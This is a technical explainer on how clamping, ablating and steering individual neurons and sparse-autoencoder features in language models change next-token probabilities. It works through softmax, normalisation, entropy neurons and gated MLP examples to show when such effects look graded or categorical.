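# Graded and Categorical Effects of Activation Interventions on Next-Token Predictions

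## What does it mean to fix a hidden unit, and what would count as a graded or a categorical effect?

A language model computes many intermediate values as it turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. An activation intervention deliberately changes some of those values while the model runs. The researcher overwrites or shifts one part of the internal state, leaves the prompt and the trained weights unchanged, and compares the new prediction with the one the model would otherwise have made. Researchers do this to find out what a part of a network contributes, and sometimes to control a model's output without retraining it. When the intervention works against a word the model was about to produce, that word might become gradually less likely, or it might drop out suddenly at some strength, or the model might lose the internal information that favored it.

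### From a prompt to a prediction

*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) uses the prompt "My favourite animal is" with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Dog" and "cat" get a fair amount of probability, and "carburettor" gets almost none. The full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

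The model reaches the probabilities through raw scores. Each token gets a score, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{dog}}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, "dog" can lose probability without any change in its own logit, simply because the logit of "cat" went up. The ratio of two probabilities is easier to handle, since the sum cancels. The logarithm of $p_{\text{dog}}/p_{\text{cat}}$, which is the log-odds of "dog" against "cat", equals $z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}$ exactly, whatever the other 128,254 tokens are doing.

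This model computes its logits through a stack of 32 layers. At each token position it keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, an attention step carries information from one token position to another, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final projection called the LM-head converts the residual stream at the last position into logits.

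An MLP consists of neurons, with 14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron compares the residual stream with its own set of weights and produces one number, its activation, which scales what the neuron adds to the stream. Davies passed the weights of all 458,752 neurons through the LM-head to see which tokens they resembled. The weights of neuron 1,442 in layer 26 strongly resembled "dog", along with "puppy" and the word for dog in other languages. That neuron is a hidden unit in the simplest sense, because its activation is a single number inside the network that a researcher can read and overwrite.

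Most neurons are less tidy, and respond to several unrelated things at once. For this reason many researchers work with units that they extract from the model afterwards. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did so for Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate two-layer network, to rewrite the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ halfway through the model as a sum of directions from a long list:

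$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, the amount of that direction present at this token. The first layer (the encoder) computes the activations and sets negative values to zero; the second (the decoder) holds the directions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, and the second penalty pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once. The sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the stream. The rest is reconstruction error, and anyone who edits a feature has to decide what to do with it.

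### Fixing units, from 2017 to 2024

Researchers were fixing hidden units before the current kind of model existed. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict Amazon reviews one byte at a time. They found a single unit that tracked sentiment, and a threshold on it sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. When they held the unit at 1 or at −1 while the network wrote, it produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described this to the public as "a direct dial". Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, intervened on directions instead of single units. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one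 set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model continued a new prompt. In 2024, researchers clamped features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known case, set out again in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

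### Four interventions, and the dose each one gives

These experiments are all called steering, but their operations differ. A unit's natural value, $a$, is the value it would have had without intervention.

Clamping replaces the unit's activation $a$ with a fixed number $c$, whatever the input. Multiplying replaces $a$ with $ka$. Ablation replaces $a$ with zero or with its average over many texts. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to the model's internal state, which shifts $a$ by the same amount each time.

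The size of the intervention, its dose, is the distance between the value a unit ends up with and the value it would have had. For a clamp that is $c - a$, and $a$ depends on the text. Suppose that a "dog" unit sits at 1 after "My favourite animal is" and at 8 after a sentence about a puppy at the vet's (both figures invented). The same setting then gives quite different doses:

| Intervention | Change to the unit | Dose when $a = 1$ | Dose when $a = 8$ |
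|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 10 | $10 - a$ | +9 | +2 |
| Multiply by 3 | $2a$ | +2 | +16 |
| Ablate to zero | $-a$ | −1 | −8 |
| Add 5 | $5$ | +5 | +5 |

Clamping a unit above its natural range changes its activation most in contexts where the unit was least active. Multiplying the activation by a fixed factor changes it most where the unit was already strongly active, and has no effect where the activation is zero. Only adding a constant changes the activation by the same amount in every context. Ablation has no adjustable strength, so it makes only one size of change in each context and can't be used alone to plot effect against size of change on a single prompt.

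For sparse autoencoder features the relation between clamping and adding is exact. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, gives the procedure behind the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments: run the encoder, overwrite the one feature, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. Since every other term returns unchanged, the new state is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

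Plain additive steering, as *Qwen-Scope* (2026) writes it, is $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, with positive $\alpha$ to amplify a feature and negative $\alpha$ to suppress it. Clamping uses the same direction but recomputes the coefficient at every token, whereas addition keeps it constant. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a steering vector that can be computed once and stored, so the autoencoder doesn't have to run while the model generates text. This vector is the feature's direction times its maximum activation times a coefficient, and it doesn't adjust for how active the feature already is. *AxBench* also tests a compromise, minimum clamping, which raises a feature to the target when it is below and otherwise leaves it alone, so the amount added is never negative.

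The distinction between the clamped value and the dose matters little for the bridge feature. The feature is at zero in nearly all text, so clamping it at ten times its maximum is a dose of ten maxima almost everywhere, and still nine where the text is already about the bridge. The distinction matters more for ordinary neurons, which are seldom at zero, and for clamps within a unit's normal range. It also matters for suppression, because clamping an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. To push a feature lower, researchers use negative values, which the encoder cannot output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes clamping a feature for errors in code at −5 times its maximum. On a line with a bug, where the feature was already active, the dose was larger than five maxima, and the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

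The term a paper uses for an intervention doesn't reliably identify the operation performed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats the Anthropic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and refers to "clamping", but the procedure it describes multiplies the feature's output by a coefficient and adds the result to the original output. A coefficient of 2 therefore triples the activation, and −1 ablates it. With a coefficient of 2 on a coffee feature, the completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. If the description is literal, the feature must have been at least faintly active on that prompt before the intervention, because tripling zero gives zero. Otherwise, the software did something closer to addition. Either way, a coefficient of 2 in this paper is not the same quantity as a clamp at twice the maximum.

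Experiments also differ in their units and in where they intervene. Davies swept the dog neuron from −500 to 500 in raw activation, Templeton and colleagues used multiples of a feature's maximum, and Radford and colleagues used −1 and 1, the ends of the scale on which they read their unit. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at every step of the text, whereas Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some token positions. Two experiments with the same nominal strength can therefore change the activations by different total amounts.

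Adding the same vector in every context does not guarantee the same change in the logits. The intervention is identical at the layer where the vector is added, but later layers compute on the altered state, and their outputs also depend on the rest of the prompt.

### Graded or categorical on which scale?

An effect is graded if its size changes gradually with the dose, and categorical if it is absent below some threshold dose and complete above it. To apply these definitions, we have to specify what we are measuring. The obvious candidates are the logit, the probability, and the token the model picks.

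Imagine, for simplicity, that only three tokens can follow "My favourite animal is", with "cat" at a logit of 3 and "elephant" at 2, and that an intervention lowers the logit of "dog" from 4 while it leaves the others alone. The arithmetic gives:

| Logit of "dog" | Log-odds, "dog" against "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 67% | dog |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 47% | dog |
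| 2.8 | −0.2 | 37% | cat |
| 0 | −3.0 | 3.5% | cat |
| −4.0 | −7.0 | 0.07% | cat |

Between the second row and the third, the logit changes only modestly and the probability falls by ten points. But under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the output switches from "dog" to "cat" and remains "cat" in the later rows. Greedy output is categorical by construction, since a token is either in first place or not, so even a smooth decline past a rival looks like a switch. Between the last two rows, the logit falls by four, as much as over all the earlier rows together, but the probability barely changes because it is already close to zero. A reader who saw only the probabilities would conclude that the intervention had no further effect.

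Many systems choose the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the fourth row, such a system would answer "dog" about once in 28 tries, so a few answers without that word are weak evidence that the probability of "dog" is tiny.

The choice of doses can also mislead. Many well-known demonstrations compare an untouched model with one strong setting, such as the bridge feature at ten times its maximum or the sentiment unit at either extreme. This comparison is good evidence that the unit has influence, but it can't establish the shape of the response, because a straight line, a gentle S-curve and a sudden step can all pass through the same two points. Averaging over prompts can also hide sudden steps. If each of a hundred prompts switches abruptly but at a different dose, the average falls smoothly even though no single prompt responds that way.

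### What people mean by "erased"

The word "erased" covers at least three different claims about "dog" in the example.

Davies reports that strong negative clamps on the dog neuron can suppress the probability of "dog" to zero. That is a fair description of a graph of probabilities, but softmax gives every token with a finite logit some positive probability, so "zero" here means too small to see.

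It may mean only that "dog" is no longer the most probable token. In the third row of the table, "dog" has lost first place but still has 37% of the probability. Anyone who sees only the generated text cannot distinguish that case from the one where "dog" has 0.07%, because the word is absent from both answers. Ronge and colleagues give an example of this kind of evidence. Their prompt asked for the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. The untouched model continued with "100% Arabica coffee", but with the coffee feature at a coefficient of −2 it wrote "100% natural" and went on about vitamins. The text doesn't show how much probability "coffee" kept.

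The strongest claim is that the model no longer holds whatever supported "dog" in any form that later processing could use. A low probability does not establish this. In another test, Ronge and colleagues suppressed a feature that turned out to respond to the letters "coff" and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so it had kept the meaning. Similarly, some of the reviews that Radford and colleagues generated with sentiment fixed to negative contain praise, and one opens with "Great little item". Fixing a unit that carries nearly all of a network's measurable sentiment therefore did not remove the positive tone from every review.

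Conversely, a model that had lost everything the prompt conveyed about animals might still put some probability on "dog", because it is a common word. It is therefore useful to distinguish suppression, which lowers a token's probability while the intervention is in force, from erasure, which removes the information itself. Some methods aim at something nearer to erasure, such as concept scrubbing, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists among the relatives of steering and which changes activations to suppress a whole concept. Clamping one unit is not meant to erase information. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the rest of the residual stream can still carry the same content. Experiments are needed to determine whether later layers do recover a suppressed token.

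## How does a change in one unit become a change in token probabilities?

The simplest case is a unit in the last layer of a stripped-down model, with nothing after it except the LM-head and softmax. The unit adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$, its output weights, to the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ in proportion to its activation. When a researcher clamps it at $c$ instead of its natural value $a$, the dose is $\delta = c - a$ and the stream becomes $\mathbf{x} + \delta\mathbf{w}$. The LM-head holds one vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the stream:

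$$z_t(\delta) = \mathbf{u}_t\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\delta\mathbf{w}) = z_t(0) + s_t\,\delta, \qquad s_t = \mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

Each logit therefore changes at a constant rate $s_t$ per unit of dose. The rates depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every prompt, but the starting logits vary by prompt.

### From logits to probabilities

The log-odds of two tokens $t$ and $r$ equal the difference of their logits, so they follow a straight line in the dose:

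$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_r} = z_t(0) - z_r(0) + (s_t - s_r)\,\delta$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this identity to justify studying logit differences. The model's preference between two tokens corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, here $\mathbf{u}_t - \mathbf{u}_r$.

Probabilities don't follow straight lines, because softmax turns each addition to a logit into a multiplication:

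$$p_t(\delta) = \frac{p_t(0)\,e^{s_t\delta}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{s_j\delta}}$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) derived this reweighting for MLP neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They split the exponent into a static score for each token, which is the $s_t$ above, and the neuron's activation on the given input. They then state that a token gains probability if the product of the two is positive and loses probability if it is negative. This is true of the token's weight before the division by the sum, but not always of its probability afterward. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so adding 3 to every $s_t$ could make them all positive without changing any probability.

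Differentiating the formula gives the correct rule. On a given prompt $a$ is fixed, so the slope is the same whether we measure it against $c$ or against the dose:

$$\frac{dp_t}{dc} = p_t\,(s_t - \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j p_j s_j$$

A token gains probability when its rate is above $\bar{s}$, the probability-weighted mean of all the rates, and loses probability when its rate is below it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the same expression for steering vectors in a simplified model.

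The comparison with the mean matters because one unit often moves the logits of related tokens together. Geva and colleagues examined neuron output vectors in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found one whose highest-scoring tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Turning down such a neuron lowers the logits of both "tea" and "coffee". If the likely continuations of a prompt are all drinks, "coffee" might lose very little probability even though its logit has dropped a lot.

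The mean $\bar{s}$ also rises with the dose, toward the highest rate in the vocabulary, because its derivative is the variance of the rates under the current probabilities, which is never negative. The token with the lowest rate is always below the mean, so its probability falls along a roughly S-shaped curve, while the probability of the token with the highest rate rises along one. The probability of a token in between rises until the mean passes that token's rate and then falls, so its curve has a hump.

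### Three tokens, worked through

In this example, "dog", "cat" and "elephant" start with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Each is two lower than in the earlier example, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This time, each unit of dose lowers the logit of "dog" by 1 and also raises the logit of "elephant" by 0.5. The logit of "cat" doesn't change.

| Dose | "dog" | "cat" | "elephant" | Log-odds, "dog" against "cat" | Most probable token |
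|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .665 | .245 | .090 | 1 | dog |
| 1 | .384 | .384 | .233 | 0 | dog and cat tie |
| 2 | .155 | .422 | .422 | −1 | cat and elephant tie |
| 3 | .049 | .359 | .592 | −2 | elephant |
| 6 | .001 | .119 | .880 | −5 | elephant |
| 10 | .000002 | .018 | .982 | −9 | elephant |

The logit of "cat" stays constant at every dose, but its probability rises from 24% to a peak of about 42% near dose 1.8, then falls to 2%. It rises at first because "dog" loses probability, and falls later because "elephant" gains nearly all of it. A researcher who tracked only the probability of "cat" might wrongly conclude that the unit directly promotes "cat" at low doses and suppresses it at high ones.

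Under greedy decoding, the output changes from "dog" to "cat" at dose 1 and from "cat" to "elephant" at dose 2, although the probabilities change gradually at both points.

The spacing of the doses affects how steep the fall in the probability of "dog" looks. The probability drops fastest at about dose 0.7, by about 29 percentage points per unit. For any token to go from 90% to 10%, its log-odds against all other tokens combined must fall by about 4.4, which here takes a little under four units of dose. If every rate were twenty times as large, the same fall would take less than a fifth of a unit, and an experiment that tried only whole-number doses would show a step even though the underlying curve was just as smooth. Showing that an effect is categorical therefore requires doses close enough together to rule out a steep slope.

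### Why the probability never reaches exactly zero

By dose 10, "dog" has a probability of about two in a million. Larger doses reduce the probability further, but never to exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite logit is always positive and softmax divides it by a finite sum. A probability of zero would require a logit of minus infinity, which finite weights and activations can't produce.

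Computers can still round a small probability to zero when they print or store it. A table with four decimal places shows "dog" as 0.0000 at dose 10. Half precision, the standard 16-bit format, has no positive value below about $6\times10^{-8}$ and rounds anything under half of that to zero. "Dog" would cross that line at about dose 13, or at about dose 71 in 32-bit format. Storing the logarithm of the probability avoids the problem, since at dose 13 the logarithm is −17.5.

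Software can also limit the logits themselves. *ConfLayers* (2026), a method that speeds up text generation by skipping layers, converts logits to 32-bit numbers and restricts their range before applying softmax, to keep the computation stable. If a program does this to a strongly suppressed token, the token's logit can stay at the lower limit even as the intervention gets stronger. The measured curve then flattens because of the software rather than the model.

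Truncated sampling can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Nucleus sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked group whose total reaches a threshold, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. With a threshold of 90%, "dog" stays in the group as long as "cat" and "elephant" together have less than 90%. They reach 90% at about dose 2.4, and the chance of sampling "dog" drops from 10% to zero. Top-*k* sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, can cause an even larger drop. If it keeps two, the chance of sampling "dog" falls to zero at about dose 1.3, when "elephant" overtakes it, although the model still gives "dog" 29%. These effects are categorical, but the sampling rule creates them. In the model's own distribution, the probability of "dog" declines smoothly over the same doses.

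Sampled text may also fail to show a change in token probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probability of a group of tokens can vary a good deal while remaining too low for the tokens to appear noticeably often. Counts of how often a concept appears in the output then look flat over a range of doses, even though the distribution is changing.

### What the final normalisation does at large doses

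A transformer doesn't pass the residual stream directly to the LM-head. It first divides the stream by a measure of its own size. In the variant called RMSNorm, that measure is the root mean square of the vector's entries, $\rho$; the older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out what follows for a logit difference: it is the sum of the contributions from all the model's components, divided by $\rho$. For a clamped unit in the last layer, the log-odds become

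$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_r} = \frac{A + B\,\delta}{\rho(\delta)}, \qquad \rho(\delta) = \operatorname{rms}(\mathbf{x}+\delta\mathbf{w})$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the starting difference and the rate of change before the division. While $\delta\mathbf{w}$ is small compared with $\mathbf{x}$, the denominator hardly changes and the line is nearly straight. Once $\delta\mathbf{w}$ is much the larger of the two, numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the dose, and the log-odds level off at $B/\operatorname{rms}(\mathbf{w})$.

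To see the difference this makes, suppose that in the three-token example $\mathbf{w}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{x}$ and one fifth as large, and that $\rho$ is 1 before the intervention. The probability of "dog" then runs as follows:

| Dose | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .665 | .665 |
| 3 | .049 | .066 |
| 6 | .0008 | .009 |
| 10 | .000002 | .003 |
| 100 | $5\times10^{-65}$ | .0006 |

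The values in the two columns are close at low doses but differ by a factor of more than a thousand at dose 10. With normalisation, the probability of "dog" does not fall below about 1 in 2,000, however high the dose.

Proposition 4.1 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues extends this to a vector $\mathbf{v}$ added at any layer, with strength $\alpha$. Every later attention and MLP step works on a normalised copy of the stream, so the amount it can add stays within fixed bounds however large $\alpha$ becomes. At the end of the network the stream is

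$$\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} + R(\alpha)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original state at the steered layer and $R(\alpha)$ collects everything the later layers add. Since $\mathbf{h}$ is constant and $R(\alpha)$ is bounded, $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ eventually swamps both, and the final normalisation divides out its length. The logits $\mathbf{y}$ therefore approach a limit that contains only the direction:

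$$\mathbf{y}(\alpha) \to \mathrm{LN}(\pm\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{W}^{\top} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \pm\infty$$

Here LN is the normalisation and $\mathbf{W}$ holds the LM-head's token vectors. The expression no longer contains the prompt, so a model steered this strongly gives almost the same distribution after "My favourite animal is" as after a line of computer code.

The limiting logits are finite, so every token's probability approaches a positive limit. But in the paper's simplified model, which lacks the normalisation, the probabilities of all tokens except those with the highest rate tend to zero. The proposition doesn't give the size of the positive limits. For some directions they might be far too small to detect, and a token's probability may dip below its limit before it settles. The theorem also assumes that the vector is present at every token position, so it doesn't apply directly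 to the experiments in which Turner and colleagues added theirs at only some positions.

Because of this limit, a near-zero probability for "dog" at an extreme dose is poor evidence that the unit has a specific connection with dogs. The probability is low partly because the prompt no longer influences the prediction, and most other words that the prompt had made likely would also have almost no probability.

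### Why the layer matters

A unit in the last layer affects the logits only through the final normalisation and the LM-head. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on last-layer neurons for this reason. Clamping an earlier unit alters the input to every later attention step and MLP. Those layers may add to the original change or counteract it, and their response can vary with the dose and the prompt, so the rate $s_t$ is no longer a constant readable from the weights. The dog neuron that Davies clamped is in layer 26 of 32, so several later layers can still respond to the change.

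Stolfo and colleagues provide some evidence of how accurate the simple formula is. They replaced the activations of individual last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small with their averages and measured the change in the model's prediction error over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation with the denominator of the final LayerNorm held at its original value. For 100 neurons chosen at random, the two results did not differ significantly. So treating the normalisation as constant introduces little error for an ordinary last-layer neuron within its normal range.

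*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested the three most important neurons in the second-to-last MLP of GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model had to complete a date with a later year. The effects on the year tokens estimated from the weights matched the measured direct effects except in magnitude. The measurements covered only the direct path from neuron to logits, so they left out any response from the last layer.

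*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable figure. They removed the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small from the final residual stream and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that kept the normalisation scale constant. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the true effect. An attention head usually contributes more to the stream than one neuron does, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of measure probably matters too. A change of scale multiplies all the logits, including any amount they share, which cancels in softmax. The 49% is therefore the error in a raw logit, not in the log-odds or the probability.

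In the same paper, Baroni and colleagues separate the effect of normalisation from other sources of curvature. They retrained GPT-2 models to use a fixed scale in place of LayerNorm, which reduced the 49% error to zero. They then tested attribution patching, which predicts the effect of a larger change by extending the output's slope at the current state in a straight line. They applied it to the residual stream before each layer, on 480 prompts. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the predictions, as it should have if LayerNorm were the main obstacle, so the researchers conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network. An early intervention passes through many of those parts, while one in the last layer passes through none.

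*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) works out exactly how steering changes the token distribution when researchers apply the vector at the softmax layer. It leaves the extension to intermediate layers, where they usually steer, as an open problem.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Some last-layer neurons have almost no effect on any particular logit but still change the whole distribution. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) described one and called it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the LayerNorm scale increased greatly and the entropy rose, while the ranking of the tokens barely changed. They also found neurons for which a higher activation lowered the entropy, so they were cautious about the mechanism.

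Stolfo and colleagues worked out most of the mechanism later that year. The LM-head of GPT-2 Small takes a 768-dimensional residual stream as input, but about a dozen of those dimensions barely affect its output. Entropy neurons have large output weights that lie almost entirely in those dimensions. When these neurons activate, they increase the norm of the residual stream without favouring any token, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the logits move closer together. When Stolfo and colleagues held the LayerNorm denominator constant, the effect of ablating these neurons fell, in some cases to a small fraction of what it had been.

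In the three-token example, an entropy neuron that doubled the scale would turn logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0. "Dog" would fall from 67% to 51%, while "cat" would rise to 31% and "elephant" to 19%. The order stays the same, so greedy decoding would show no effect. Someone who measured only the probability of "dog" might think the neuron mildly suppresses that word, although it has no connection with dogs. Measuring the log-odds of "dog" against "elephant" could lead to the same mistake, because they fall from 2 to 1. To recognize the change in scale, one has to compare many tokens and see that all the logit differences shrink by the same factor.

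A single entropy neuron can strongly affect the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences whose second half repeated the first, so that the model could predict the next token with great confidence. During the repeat, they prevented one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half. The entropy of the predictions dropped by up to 70%, because the neuron's higher activation had been reducing the model's confidence.

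The team also found such neurons in models from four other families, including LLaMA2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares their effect to that of the temperature setting used in sampling, and reports that largely the same neurons play this role before and after post-training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B these neurons have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large output weights do not identify them in every model.

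Baroni and colleagues' retrained models provide a direct test of the mechanism. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation increased the prediction error. In the version retrained without LayerNorm, the same intervention had no effect. In a control model retrained with LayerNorm, the effect was weaker than in the original but did not vanish, so retraining alone accounts for only part of the reduction.

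Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which shift the whole vocabulary by the direct route. Each one changes every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, so it fits the simple formula with a rate $s_t$ that depends on frequency. Clamping one would raise or lower the logits of "dog" and any equally common word by the same amount, so the log-odds between them would not change.

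## What happens when a single neuron is held at different values?

Davies measured whole response curves for two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, including the dog neuron. Davies set each neuron to values between −500 and 500 on a single prompt and recorded the probability of one token.

Each neuron in this model reads the residual stream through two sets of weights, and Davies decoded the up-projection weights into tokens. When the dog neuron was held at strongly negative values, the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" was about zero, and at strongly positive values it was over 0.9. The probability rises through the values in between, so the effect is graded on this prompt and on the probability scale.

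Neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, decodes to "California". Its curve slopes in the opposite direction from the one for "dog", and strongly negative values raised the probability of "California" to about 1. The curve is also much steeper, so most of the change occurs in a small part of the range.

Davies then turned to the chat version of the model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Over 75% of its up-projection neurons have the same top token as in the original model, so further training preserved most of the decoded meanings. Davies reports that the chat model always discussed dogs when asked about its favourite animal with the dog neuron held at 145.

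### What the two curves can show

These examples cover two neurons with one prompt each, and both neurons decode to a clear concept, which most neurons don't. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks down the weights of single neurons into several groups of tokens, including one neuron in Google's Gemma-2-2B-it that combines time markers, negation and programming terms for graphical interfaces. Holding a neuron like that at 500 would presumably affect several unrelated sets of words at once, so a graph of any one word would show little of what the neuron does.

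The flat ends of the curves are also hard to interpret. Probabilities of 0.5% and 0.0005% look the same on the graph, but the log-odds of "dog" against all other tokens are −5.3 at the first and −12.2 at the second. The visible rise from 0.5% to 90% covers about 7.5 units of log-odds, so a change almost as large could occur where the curve looks flat. Similarly, 99.5% and 99.9995% look alike for "California" at the top of the graph.

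The chat result uses a third scale, whether a whole answer mentions dogs. This measure saturates early. If "dog" had only a 10% chance at each of 30 places in an answer, independently of the others, about 96% of answers would still contain the word. So even if the model always talks about dogs at 145, the probability of "dog" at that value may be well below its peak. Answers at lower values would be needed to tell whether the shift to dogs was gradual or sudden.

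### How large is a clamp of 500?

How to interpret the sweep depends on whether the dog neuron often reaches 500 by itself or normally stays below 5. Measurements of similar models suggest that it normally stays below 5. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) sampled web text and plotted the values inside the MLPs of Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Davies's model, at three depths. The values peak sharply around zero. *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 65% of the gate values (explained below) in the same model's first layer are under 0.1.

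*Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024), however, found that models with this type of MLP usually have large activations near the first and last layers. That could matter more for the California neuron, which is in the last layer, than for the dog neuron. None of these measurements covers either neuron. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions and example texts for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which would be a good place to start looking for the two neurons' natural ranges.

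If the neuron's natural value is within a few units of zero, the clamp value nearly equals the dose, and almost the whole sweep lies outside the neuron's normal range. Suppose the log-odds of "dog" rose in a straight line from −5.3 at −500 to 2.2 at 500. Each unit of the clamp would add 0.0075, so a change of five units, which might be an ordinary fluctuation, would move a probability of 50% by about one percentage point. The real slope near zero could be several times steeper, because the low end of the curve may be much lower than it looks and because normalisation flattens the response at large doses. Even then, the neuron's effect in ordinary use could be slight, despite the large changes at the ends of the curve.

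Values far outside the normal range also put later layers into states they weren't trained to handle. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender in language models, raises this concern even about setting neurons to zero or to their average, since the resulting combination of activations may never have occurred in training. The concern is much stronger when a neuron is held at 500.

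### The clamp passes through a gate

GPT-2's neurons each read the residual stream once. A neuron in Llama reads it twice, with two different sets of weights, and multiplies the results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how this works. The gate weights produce one number, $g$, and the up-projection weights produce another, $q$. The neuron then adds to the stream

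$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\; q\; \mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. For large positive $g$, Swish returns almost exactly $g$. For large negative $g$ it returns almost zero, which closes the gate. In between there is a shallow dip below zero, reaching about −0.28 when $g$ is near −1.3.

Davies clamped the up-projection value, $q$. The gate still depends on the prompt, and it decides how much of the clamp gets through and with which sign. These are the multiples of $\mathbf{w}$ that the neuron would add at the two ends of the sweep:

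| $g$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ | Clamp at 500 | Clamp at −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 1,964 | −1,964 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 366 | −366 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −134 | 134 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −36 | 36 |
| −10 | −0.0005 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The same clamp can shift the residual stream thousands of times more on one prompt than on another, or shift it in the opposite direction. This difference won't show up in a sweep on a single prompt, because the gate keeps the same value throughout, as long as the clamp doesn't change the text or the earlier layers.

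In most neurons of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the gate weights and up-projection weights are nearly at right angles to each other. Often, though, both respond to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Such a neuron responds strongly in its usual direction only when both sets of weights detect the concept. Clamping the up-projection value overrides only one of these checks. If the dog neuron works like this, its gate would be more open after "My favourite animal is" than in the middle of a tax form, where a clamp of 500 might do little. That is a guess about this neuron, but Davies's prompt may well be a favourable test, since "dog" is a likely answer even without the clamp.

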